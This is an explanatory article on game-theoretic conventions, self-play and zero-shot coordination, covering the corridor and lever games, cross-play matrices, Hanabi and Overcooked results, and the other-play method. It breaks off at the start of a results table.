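# Self-play conventions and zero-shot coordination: would AI agents from different developers share rules of possession?

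## Coordination games, conventions and self-play

Two software agents from different companies request the last free slot in a shared booking system, a fraction of a second apart. Each agent can take the slot or yield it. If both take it, the bookings collide, and if both yield, the slot stays empty. They can avoid both outcomes if they both follow the rule that the agent whose request came first takes the slot and the other yields. The reverse rule, under which the later agent takes it, would also work if both agents followed it.

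Each company can train its own agents to follow one of these rules. Suppose the first company's agents follow the first rule and the second company's agents follow the reverse. When the first company's agent arrives first, both agents take the slot. When it arrives second, both yield. They fail every time, although each would have succeeded with a partner from its own company. In machine learning, zero-shot coordination is the general task of training agents to succeed with an unfamiliar partner at their first meeting, with no chance to adapt.

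### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several agents choose actions and each agent's result depends on all their choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one agent. A policy is an agent's full rule for choosing actions, given everything it has seen so far. Two robots approaching each other in a narrow corridor play about the simplest game that raises the problem. They pass if both keep to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they collide. In each cell below, the first number is robot A's payoff and the second is robot B's.

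| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest payoff available given the other agents' policies. If B keeps left with probability p, A expects a payoff of p from keeping left and 1 − p from keeping right, so left is the best response whenever p is above one half. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each is a best response to the others. The passing game has three equilibria: both robots keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side at random with even odds. In the third, neither robot can gain by changing its policy alone, but they collide half the time and expect only 0.5 each.

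The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so believing the prediction would make it false. This argument is powerful when a game has only one equilibrium, but players can't use it to work out which equilibrium to expect when there are several.

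A wrong guess can also do far more harm than it does in the corridor. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes a game in which one action gives both players 3 if they both choose it, but gives a player −26 if the partner does something else. The other action gives both players 1 if they both choose it and 0 if they differ. A player who believes with probability p that the partner will choose the first action should choose it only if 3p − 26(1 − p) exceeds 1 − p, which requires p above 0.9. A player who is 80 percent sure should therefore choose the second action, even though the first leads to the better equilibrium.

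### Lewis on convention

Lewis was after an account of how language could rest on convention when nobody ever met to agree on it (and could hardly have held the meeting without a language). His answer was that a convention needs no agreement. It needs a recurring coordination problem and a set of expectations that keep one solution going. His fuller definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population facing a recurrent situation. R is a convention if the following hold, and if it is common knowledge in the population that they hold:

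1. all the members of the population follow R;
2. each of them expects the rest to follow it;
3. their preferences over the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike;
4. as long as no more than one person departs from R, each member wants the whole population to follow it;
5. some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have the same backing if no more than one person departed from it.

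Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions to conformity.

Lewis's best example comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. The call could resume only if one party rang back while the other waited. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rings back. Lewis notes that it could instead have been the called party, the older of the two, or whoever came first in the alphabet. He also points out that a single precedent never determines a rule by itself. Suppose you rang me yesterday, and you rang back when the line dropped. Today I ring you and the line drops again. Yesterday's success fits both "you ring back" and "the original caller rings back", but under the first rule you should now ring, and under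 the second I should. People still manage to coordinate because they tend to notice the same analogies, and because further cases rule some of them out.

The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. Sometimes the alternative is equally good, as with keeping left instead of right, but Lewis required only that it be good enough for everyone to do their part if the others did. If the rule were that the called party rings back, that person might have to look up the number, but the town could have lived with it. Later philosophers have treated arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Cailin O'Connor's proposal to measure it by how likely each solution was to emerge. On that view, a rule can be a convention even if most groups would have reached it.

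According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account is still arguably the received view in philosophy. It fits trained software awkwardly in one respect, because it requires common knowledge of the alternatives and few programs have anything like that. Tyler Burge objected to this requirement. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still speak it by convention because they could as easily have learned another. Burge's version suits programs better, since a robot that has only ever met partners who keep left follows a convention in his sense, even if it has no representation of keeping right.

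*Convention for One Thought* also argues that a convention doesn't need a group, because a single person can settle on arbitrary patterns that coordinate their past and future selves. A program does something similar when its only partners are copies of itself.

### Focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without precedent or communication. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described trying puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. When asked to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching their partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out to all the players for reasons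 outside the payoffs.

Lewis remarks that even a uniquely bad option can be focal, so long as everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it. It helps a great deal if the option is the only one of its kind. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who preferred a crossroads each picked a different one.

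Focal points depend on who is playing. Schelling's respondents were largely students in New England, and in Aaron Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005) he explained why they chose Grand Central. Most colleges there admitted only men or only women, couples met in New York, and the trains all came into Grand Central. When he put the question to students decades later, they almost never gave that answer. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) argue in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a focal point works through labels that mean something to both parties because of a shared background. If one developer's program receives the words "heads" and "tails" but another's receives only two action codes, the programs have no shared reason to choose heads. Whether agents from different developers share such a background is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between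 a program trained from nothing on one game and a program trained on human writing.

### Common interests and mixed motives

The two robots in the corridor are playing a game of common interest, because every outcome is as good for one as for the other. Two-player zero-sum games such as chess are the opposite extreme, since one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most situations fall somewhere in between, and game theorists call them mixed-motive games.

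The free slot is one of these, because each agent would rather get it than let the other have it. Myerson analyses a game with this same structure, in which two players each claim or give up something worth V, and each loses c if both claim it.

| | B takes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A takes | −c, −c | V, 0 |
| A yields | 0, V | 0, 0 |

The game again has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent takes and the other yields. In the third, each takes with probability V/(V + c), which is 0.99 with Myerson's figures of V = 99 and c = 1. The agents then clash nearly every time, and each has an expected payoff of zero.

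The agents can do much better if both can observe the same signal. Suppose each is equally likely to arrive first and both can see who did. If both follow the rule "first takes, second yields", each expects V/2, or 49.5, and neither gains by breaking the rule alone. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann. The reverse rule also yields 49.5 each. If the two agents follow opposite rules, as in the opening example, they clash half the time and leave the slot empty the other half. Each then averages −0.5, which is worse than the random equilibrium.

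Schelling found that focal points still work when interests diverge. He gave one player a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. The first could erase the X and the second could write one. If exactly one sheet had an X at the end, its holder would get $3 and the other player $2; otherwise neither would get anything. The sample was tiny and the stakes were imaginary, but 18 of the 22 people who started with the X left it alone, and 14 of the 19 who started with a blank sheet left it blank, although that meant settling for the smaller prize. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than any change.

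Strictly, Lewis's definition excludes some rules of this sort. It covers only problems in which shared interest predominates, and its fourth clause requires each party to want the others to conform. The economist Robert Sugden objected that this leaves out conventions of property, such as a rule that whoever already possesses a contested item fights for it and the other gives way. The one who gives way may well wish the possessor would back down. Sugden's wider usage is more practical for software agents, and machine-learning researchers already lean towards it. For example, Lerer and Peysakhovich, in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), treat a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game.

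### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a game for several players, it also needs other players, and the easiest to supply is the program itself. In self-play, one learning program controls every player. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest version, for symmetric games, in which a single policy plays both sides and the software swaps the two players' positions in the input before the second player moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way.

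This works in two-player zero-sum games for a mathematical reason. By the minimax theorem, as *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains, each player has an optimal strategy that guarantees a certain value whatever the opponent does. If that value is v for the first player, every optimal policy for the first player secures at least v, and every optimal policy for the second holds the first to at most v. The expected result when any two such policies meet is therefore exactly v, whether or not they trained together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe optimal policies as interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. (Against weak opponents, one optimal policy may win by more than another.) In games with hidden information, such as poker, plain self-play can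 cycle through strategies without settling on an optimal one, but researchers have algorithms that avoid this.

The corridor does not have this property. "Both left" and "both right" are each optimal, but a robot from a pair that goes left will collide with one from a pair that goes right. Self-play searches for policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂), their expected total reward when they play together. Both solutions do this, and the formula has no term for play with any other partner. Treutlein and colleagues observe that each training run would settle on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs would crash half the time. Researchers measure such losses as the cross-play gap, which is the score with partners from the same run minus the score with partners from other runs.

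More computing power does not help. Bakhtin and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), give the example of a program that learns from scratch, with no human data, in a cooperative game where players can send each other free-form messages. It will almost certainly not end up using English, however long it trains. The trouble comes specifically from needing a partner's cooperation. They note that self-play has also done well beyond two-player games, in six-player poker, which is still highly adversarial.

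### Partial observation and two test games

In the corridor, each robot sees everything that matters, but often each agent sees only part of the situation, and its partner sees a different part. The standard model for cooperative games of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the world is in some state, and each agent receives its own observation of it. Each agent then picks an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. All the agents receive the same reward, and the world moves to a new state.

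Partial observation makes far more conventions possible, because an action can also convey information. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives a simple example. One of two hands is dealt at random, and only the first player sees which. That player can then send the others one of two signals, and either signal can stand for either hand. A team that has settled on one code plays perfectly, but a newcomer who learned the opposite code infers the wrong hand from every signal.

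Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, is a larger example of this problem. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that fits on no pile, and losing the third ends the game. Otherwise the game ends when the piles are complete, or after each player has had one more turn once the deck runs out. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meaning. "This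 card is red" might tell a partner to play the card at once or to keep it safe, and the rules don't specify which.

Overcooked is a video game about a shared kitchen, and researchers use a stripped-down version with two cooks on a small grid. At each step a cook moves one square, stays put, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. To serve a soup, the pair must put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. Both cooks earn the same reward for each soup served, and they have a fixed time to serve as many as they can. Both see the whole kitchen, so neither has to signal what the other can't see. They still have to settle who fetches the onions and who fetches the dishes, and in the narrower kitchens, who steps aside when they meet.

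## How self-play produces arbitrary conventions

Nothing in the corridor game favours left over right. But a self-play run almost always ends with both robots consistently keeping to one side, because they adapt to each other at the same time.

### From a slight lean to a fixed rule

Suppose that early in training, robot B keeps left 51 percent of the time. Robot A's expected reward is then 0.51 for keeping left and 0.49 for keeping right. Reinforcement learning makes actions with higher rewards more likely, so even this small difference shifts A slightly towards left. Keeping left now has a slightly higher expected reward for B too, so B shifts the same way, and the advantage of left grows with every round.

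A simple learning rule shows how quickly self-play can settle on a convention. Both robots keep left with probability p. After each round of practice, both add to p one tenth of the payoff of keeping left minus the payoff of keeping right, which is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At p = 0.51 the difference is 0.02, so p rises to 0.512. Each update multiplies the distance from one half by 1.2. After 10 updates p is about 0.56, after 20 it is 0.88, and after 22 both robots always keep left. If they start at 0.49 instead, they always keep right after 22 updates.

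When p is exactly one half, both sides give the same payoff and nothing pushes p either way. A real program can't stay there, because its neural network starts with random values and it estimates payoffs from a limited number of games, in which the robots will happen to pass on one side more often than on the other. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) contains a proof that the balanced state is also unstable for many agents connected in a network, and that if a weighted sum of their small initial leanings favours one action, they all end up choosing it.

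Researchers usually repeat a training run by changing only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator behind the software's chance events. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* describes how this can change the convention agents learn in a traffic game, where ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals and each sees only its own surroundings. Some runs produced agents that drive on the left, and others produced agents that drive on the right. The agents earned high rewards with their training partners and lower rewards with partners from a run that produced the opposite convention.

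Training runs don't always split evenly between the possible conventions. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. In the corridor the two basins are equally large, but in a stag hunt, where agents must take a risk to reach a joint goal, the same researchers found that self-play very rarely reaches one of the possible conventions. So two developers who train separately might well end up with the same convention if its basin is large enough. By O'Connor's measure, that convention would also be less arbitrary.

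### Symmetry and symmetry breaking

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues define it as a one-to-one mapping φ that satisfies three conditions for all states s and s′, actions a, observations o and agents i:

1. P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the game moves between relabelled states with the same probabilities as before;
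2. R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s), so the rewards stay the same;
3. O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i), so each agent receives the relabelled observation exactly as often as it received the original.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also requires φ to preserve the probabilities of the starting states.

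In the corridor, swapping left and right is a symmetry only if we swap them for both robots, because swapping them for just one would turn every successful pass into a collision. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry, so there are 120 symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. Reordering the card numbers isn't a symmetry, because each pile has to run from 1 to 5.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If the policy π chooses action a after some history τ, then φ(π) chooses φ(a) after φ(τ). Forkel and colleagues call a policy symmetry-equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ of the game, and symmetry-breaking otherwise. "Keep left" is symmetry-breaking because swapping left and right turns it into "keep right". Choosing each side with equal probability is symmetry-equivariant because the swap leaves the policy unchanged.

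Relabeling both partners' policies in the same way doesn't change the game, so their expected reward stays the same: J(φ(π)) = J(π). Every symmetry-breaking policy therefore has a relabeled version with the same self-play score, and that score alone can't determine which of the two training produces.

Two training runs can also settle on incompatible rules that aren't related by an exact symmetry. In Lewis's telephone example, this would be like one town having the original caller ring back and another having the older person do it.

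### A game with a safe option

The corridor offers no good way to avoid choosing a side, but Forkel and colleagues describe a game that does. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the cell for that pair of actions.

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
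| **Player chooses 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping actions 1 and 2 for both players leaves the payoff table unchanged, but swapping either with action 3 does not. The highest payoff is 2, and a pair trained in self-play can reach it by both choosing action 1 or both choosing action 2. If separate runs are equally likely to end on either, a player who meets a partner from another run gets 2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging 0. An agent that always chose action 3 would get 1 whatever its partner did, whether or not they had trained together.

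Self-play can still steer a pair away from the safe action, action 3. Suppose the partner chooses the three actions with probabilities a, b and c. Action 1 then has an expected payoff of 2a − 2b + c, and action 3 has a payoff of 1, which equals a + b + c. Action 1 is therefore better whenever a is more than three times b. Action 3 is the best response to a partner with no clear preference, and to a stranger who could equally well favour 1 or 2. But once a training partner chooses action 1 more than three times as often as action 2, the risky action has the higher expected payoff, and the pair has an incentive to strengthen the habit.

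### Cross-play matrices

To find out whether separate runs have settled on compatible rules, researchers pair up the resulting agents and arrange the scores in a cross-play matrix. The cell in row i and column j holds the average score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The diagonal therefore contains the self-play scores, and every other cell contains a cross-play score. For S runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages in a way that amounts to this:

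SP = (1/S) Σᵢ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²)

XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²)

The cross-play gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score (SP − XP). Suppose we train four pairs on the three-action game, and the first two end on action 1 while the other two end on action 2.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Run 2** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Run 3** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
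| **Run 4** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The diagonal averages 2. Of the other twelve cells, four hold 2 and eight hold −2, so the cross-play average is about −0.67 and the gap is about 2.67. The pattern is more informative than the averages because it shows two groups of runs that succeed among themselves and fail with each other. Four runs are also too few to rely on. Over many runs, the cross-play average would approach 0. There is also a one in eight chance that all four runs would end on the same action, which would fill the matrix with 2s and leave no gap.

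Wolski and colleagues had a related problem in Yokai, a newer test game for cooperation. Three of the eight seeds for one version of their program produced noticeably weaker agents. If every agent plays every other, a few weak agents lower the scores in a large share of the pairings. The researchers therefore used each seed in only one pairing per version when they estimated the uncertainty of their averages.

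The main question in one study was whether different seeds are a fair substitute for different developers. The researchers wrote 22 versions of one training program, which varied in details such as the network design, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded 11 versions that did poorly in self-play. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the details made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for the usual method of testing with different seeds, but it falls well short of a test with real developers. All the versions used the same underlying algorithm and other-play, a form of self-play designed to keep agents from relying on shared labels. Agents trained by plain self-play might be more sensitive to such details.

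### Hanabi agents that misread each other

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, reported some of the first results of this kind in Hanabi. They took the ten best agents from 50 separate runs of one learning method, ACHA, added the best agent from another, Rainbow, and had every pairing play 1,000 two-player games. All the agents scored 20 or more with their own partners. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents got almost nothing with anyone else. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because a team that lost all its lives got zero, however many cards it had already played.

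The ACHA agents had learned quite different conventions. One used colour hints to indicate that its partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another chose the colour of its hint to indicate which card its partner could play.

Rainbow agents, by contrast, learned nearly identical strategies in every run. They mostly hinted numbers, typically to indicate that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agents remembered only the last action, which left fewer strategies to choose from. They also explored so randomly at first that they lost every game, which may have given every run effectively the same starting point. If so, each run still locked into a convention, but chance had less influence on which one.

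Hu and colleagues found an even wider gap in 2020. They trained 12 agents by self-play, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had every pairing play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners but 2.52 with each other, a clear example of near-perfect play that doesn't carry over to new partners. The second figure is now out of date, and other-play alone raised it to 15.32 in the same study.

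Hu and colleagues tabulated how each agent responded to each of its partner's moves over 1,000 games of self-play. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". When the two played together, the second agent would keep a card it should have discarded and play one its partner had never recommended, which could lose them a life.

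### Overcooked with human partners

A self-play agent has not trained with people either. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the simplified Overcooked kitchens to study coordination between people and AI. They recorded people playing together, trained a program to imitate those players, and then trained agents to cook with that program. They compared these agents with agents trained by self-play and with agents trained in a population of other programs.

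Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online, assigned each of them one type of agent, and had them play in all five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model outscored both other types in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the other two. Their lead was smaller than in simulations with an imitated human. The researchers suspect that real people narrowed the gap by working out what the self-play agents were trying to do and adjusting to them.

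Some of the failures look like clashing conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, on a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one. An agent would wait there for its human partner to collect the soup while the person was filling the bottom pot.

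The second case has another possible explanation. An agent that has never seen anyone use the bottom pot may not know what to do when someone does. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, because their population-trained agents should have been more robust and still failed, and a planning program that could handle any situation showed the same broad trend. They accepted, though, that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

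### Competing explanations for a gap

Some agents do badly with strangers because they play badly in general. This explanation is the easiest to check, because such agents will also score low in self-play. Roughly a third of the two-player ACHA runs were stuck below 15 points, so it matters that Bard and colleagues tested only the best ten. Poor general play can't explain the result of Hu and colleagues, because nearly all their agents scored close to perfect with their own partners.

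An agent can also play well with its own partner but fail in unfamiliar situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, illustrate this with a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, must guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always guess correctly without agreeing on a convention with Alice. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the few bulbs its own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of those partners.

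The cure in that game can be used as a test in others, by training each agent in a wider range of situations, without letting it practise with agents from other runs, and measuring how much of the gap remains. When Gessler and colleagues did this in the original Overcooked, the gap fell from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen but only from 118 to 71 in the ring, where agents can disagree about which way to go round. They conclude that unfamiliar situations account for most of the failures in Overcooked, and they built a new version of the game in which the same remedy falls far short. In an extreme case from Hanabi, Bard and colleagues tried to pair their ACHA agents with a hand-written program called SmartBot. SmartBot crashed in every game, because the ACHA agents made moves that its programmer had assumed nobody would make.

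Cross-play scores also depend on training settings. When Hu and colleagues had their self-play agents also predict whether each card was playable, the average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65, while the self-play score barely changed. They also tested a published self-play agent, chosen for its good cross-play, which scored 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Using another method, Forkel and colleagues raised the average from 15.45 to 24.45 just by making agents act more randomly during training.

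These results mean that a large gap depends on both the game and the training method, so the 2.52 is not a property of Hanabi or of self-play in general. They don't show that the agents with the lower scores had no arbitrary conventions. A setting can close the gap by leading every run to the same convention, or by discouraging conventions that depend on arbitrary labels.

If clashing conventions cause the failures, both agents should still act purposefully but interpret the same move in opposite ways, and the cross-play matrix may show groups of runs whose agents work well together. Relabelling is a sharper test. If left and right are swapped for one of two colliding robots, they will pass each other every time. In Hanabi, one could try all 120 reorderings of the colours on one partner. If one of them restored the score, the two agents would have been using the same strategy with different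 labels. Otherwise, the failures would have another cause, perhaps that the agents' codes differ in more than their labels.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, object that a drop in score never reveals what a convention was or where the agents used it. They look for conventions in Hanabi without swapping partners. For every card played, they calculate the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If plays fail less often than predicted, the player is probably getting extra meaning from the partner's moves. They call the difference between the predicted and actual failure rates the convention gap, which is separate from the cross-play gap. In one group of trained agents, cards played right after a colour hint failed about 40 percentage points less often than predicted.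 The measure isn't conclusive, because a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards would produce the same effect.

Fukushima and Puphal also blocked particular kinds of play and compared the loss in points with the loss from blocking equally frequent plays at random. Blocking a single kind lowered the agents' score little more than the random blocks did, partly because the agents began to convey the same meaning in other situations. Blocking several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77. An agent's conventions can thus substitute for each other, and removing one may not show how much the agent depends on the rest.

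Human players had a larger convention gap than any of the agents, at 26 percentage points. Their games came from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. A second collection of games from the same platform showed almost the same pattern across situations. Relying heavily on conventions therefore doesn't show that the conventions are private.

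## The zero-shot coordination problem and other-play

People who join that Hanabi platform can read its conventions before their first game. Hu and colleagues asked what developers should do when nobody has written any conventions down. In their setup, several developers each build an agent, and the agents later meet in cooperative games that nobody can list in advance. The developers may agree beforehand on how to train their agents, but not on how the agents should play.

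### What the developers may agree on

The developers have to choose a learning rule, a procedure that takes a game's description and returns a policy for each player. "Train by self-play until the score stops rising" is a learning rule, whereas "keep left" is a policy for one particular game. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several manufacturers, which encounter new traffic situations every day. The manufacturers could agree on a training method, but they could never go through every situation and decide who gives way.

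In this version, zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding the best learning rule under four conditions:

1. all the players receive the same reward, and every developer knows the rules of the game;
2. the developers all use the same learning rule, but each trains alone;
3. they share no labels for the game's states, observations and actions;
4. the agents meet for a single game with policies that training has already fixed, and neither developer has any record of how the other's agent plays.

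An agent can still respond to its partner during the game, since a policy covers everything the agent might observe, but it can't keep learning. The third condition keeps developers from using shared labels to set a convention in advance. If one developer's software numbers a row of levers from the left and another's numbers it from the right, an agreement to pull lever 3 will send the agents to different levers. The developers can still rely on anything that follows from the rules of the game, such as which lever gives the highest reward.

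### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research, doesn't assume a shared learning rule. It aims to build one agent that can work with teammates it has never met, whoever built them. Peter Stone and colleagues set this as a formal challenge in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) identifies three assumptions behind it. The agent and its teammates have had no chance to coordinate beforehand. The agent can't change its teammates' policies, although it can act in ways they react to. And they all share a goal, although some teammates may also have other goals that don't conflict with it.

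Their example is a casual football match among strangers. A newcomer might guess that a fast teammate would make a good striker, but can't hold a training session first or impose a formation. Software agents often handle this with a library of teammate types. They watch what a teammate does, update the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, and plan accordingly.

The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all the agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues instead distinguish a zero-shot agent, which arrives with a finished policy, from an ad hoc agent, which usually learns about its teammates as it plays. The ad hoc agent must also cope with any competent teammate. The zero-shot agent only has to do well with agents whose developers were preparing for strangers too, and this assumption about the partner can change which action is best.

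### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduce their method with the lever game, in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. When every lever pays 1, the levers differ only in their labels, so the players can do no better than pull at random and match one time in ten.

Now suppose that one of the levers pays only 0.9. Two players who guess among the other nine match with probability 1/9, so each expects about 0.11. If both pull the lever that pays less, each gets 0.9, which is nine times what they could expect when all ten levers paid the same.

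The odd lever stands out like the single house on Schelling's map, but it does so through its payoff, so the players need no common background to notice it. The exact payoff hardly matters, because two players do better by choosing the odd lever than by guessing as long as it pays more than 1/9.

Self-play never finds this solution, because two players who train together can learn to pull the same full-paying lever and get 1. An ad hoc agent that prepares for such partners won't find it either. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pull one of the nine. The expected payoffs look like this:

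| | Partner pulls one of the nine at random | Partner pulls the odd lever |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pulls one of the nine at random** | 1/9 | 0 |
| **Agent pulls the odd lever** | 0 | 0.9 |

The choice of a learning rule is therefore a coordination game too. A developer who switches to the odd lever while everyone else uses self-play gets nothing, instead of an expected 1/9. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the developers can agree on the rule. Real developers may not have agreed on one, but in this game they would need little confidence in each other to choose the odd lever. If the partner pulls it with probability q, pulling it yields an expected 0.9q and guessing among the other levers yields (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.11.

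### The other-play objective

Other-play is a general method for finding options like the odd lever. Where self-play maximises the expected reward J(π¹, π²), other-play maximises a different quantity:

π* = arg max over π of E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, φ(π²) is the second player's policy after the relabelling φ, and E is the average over those symmetries. A pair of policies therefore scores well only if the first player does well on average across all relabelled versions of the second player's policy.

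In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways of reordering the nine full-paying levers. If both players have learned to pull the same full-paying lever, a random reordering makes the second player equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the pair's other-play score is 1/9. No reordering moves the odd lever, so a pair that pulls it scores 0.9.

Other-play also picks the safe option in the three-action game that Forkel and colleagues describe, because a pair that always chooses action 3 has an other-play score of 1, while a pair that always chooses action 1 scores 0. In the corridor, however, every policy scores exactly 0.5. The robots have no safe option there because swapping left and right leaves neither side unchanged.

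Hu and colleagues justify the objective with a short proof:

1. Relabelling both policies in the same way leaves the reward unchanged, so J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²))) for any two symmetries φ₁ and φ₂.
2. Since this holds for every φ₁, drawing φ₁ at random as well doesn't change the average.
3. If φ₂ is uniformly random, then φ₂ followed by φ₁ is uniformly random too, just as cutting a well-shuffled deck leaves it well shuffled. So φ₂(π²) can stand in for φ₁(φ₂(π²)).
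4. The other-play score therefore equals the average of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)), where φ₁ and φ₂ are independent.

This last average is the expected reward of two players who each independently pick a relabelled version of their policy at random. Developers who share no labels are in the same position. Their learning rule cannot favour one relabelled version of a policy over another, so each version is equally likely to come out of training. They can choose only which mixture of relabelled policies to draw from, and other-play selects the mixture with the highest expected reward.

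Hu and colleagues call a set of learning rules a meta-equilibrium if no developer can gain by being the only one to switch rules. They conclude that the best possible meta-equilibrium is for every developer to use other-play. In the table above, universal self-play is also a meta-equilibrium, but it yields 1/9 instead of 0.9.

### Training with a random relabelling for each agent

At the start of each training game, the software draws a random symmetry for each agent separately, which avoids computing the full average over symmetries. Each agent sees the game through its own relabelling, and the software translates its actions back. The rules and rewards stay the same, so a developer can add other-play to almost any self-play method. Hu and colleagues compare this relabelling to training an object detector on pictures from many camera angles, so that it learns to ignore the angle.

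In Hanabi, the relabelling reorders the colours. Suppose an agent starts using red hints to mean "play your newest card" and green hints to mean "discard your oldest". Its partner sees the red hint as green in one game and as blue in the next. The partner can't tell which message the agent meant, so neither has any reason to keep the code. The relabelling doesn't change number hints, so the agents can still give those any extra meaning.

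### Hanabi results from 2020

Hu and colleagues added other-play to an existing self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. They also combined other-play with the auxiliary task of predicting whether each card is playable. They again trained 12 agents for each method.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
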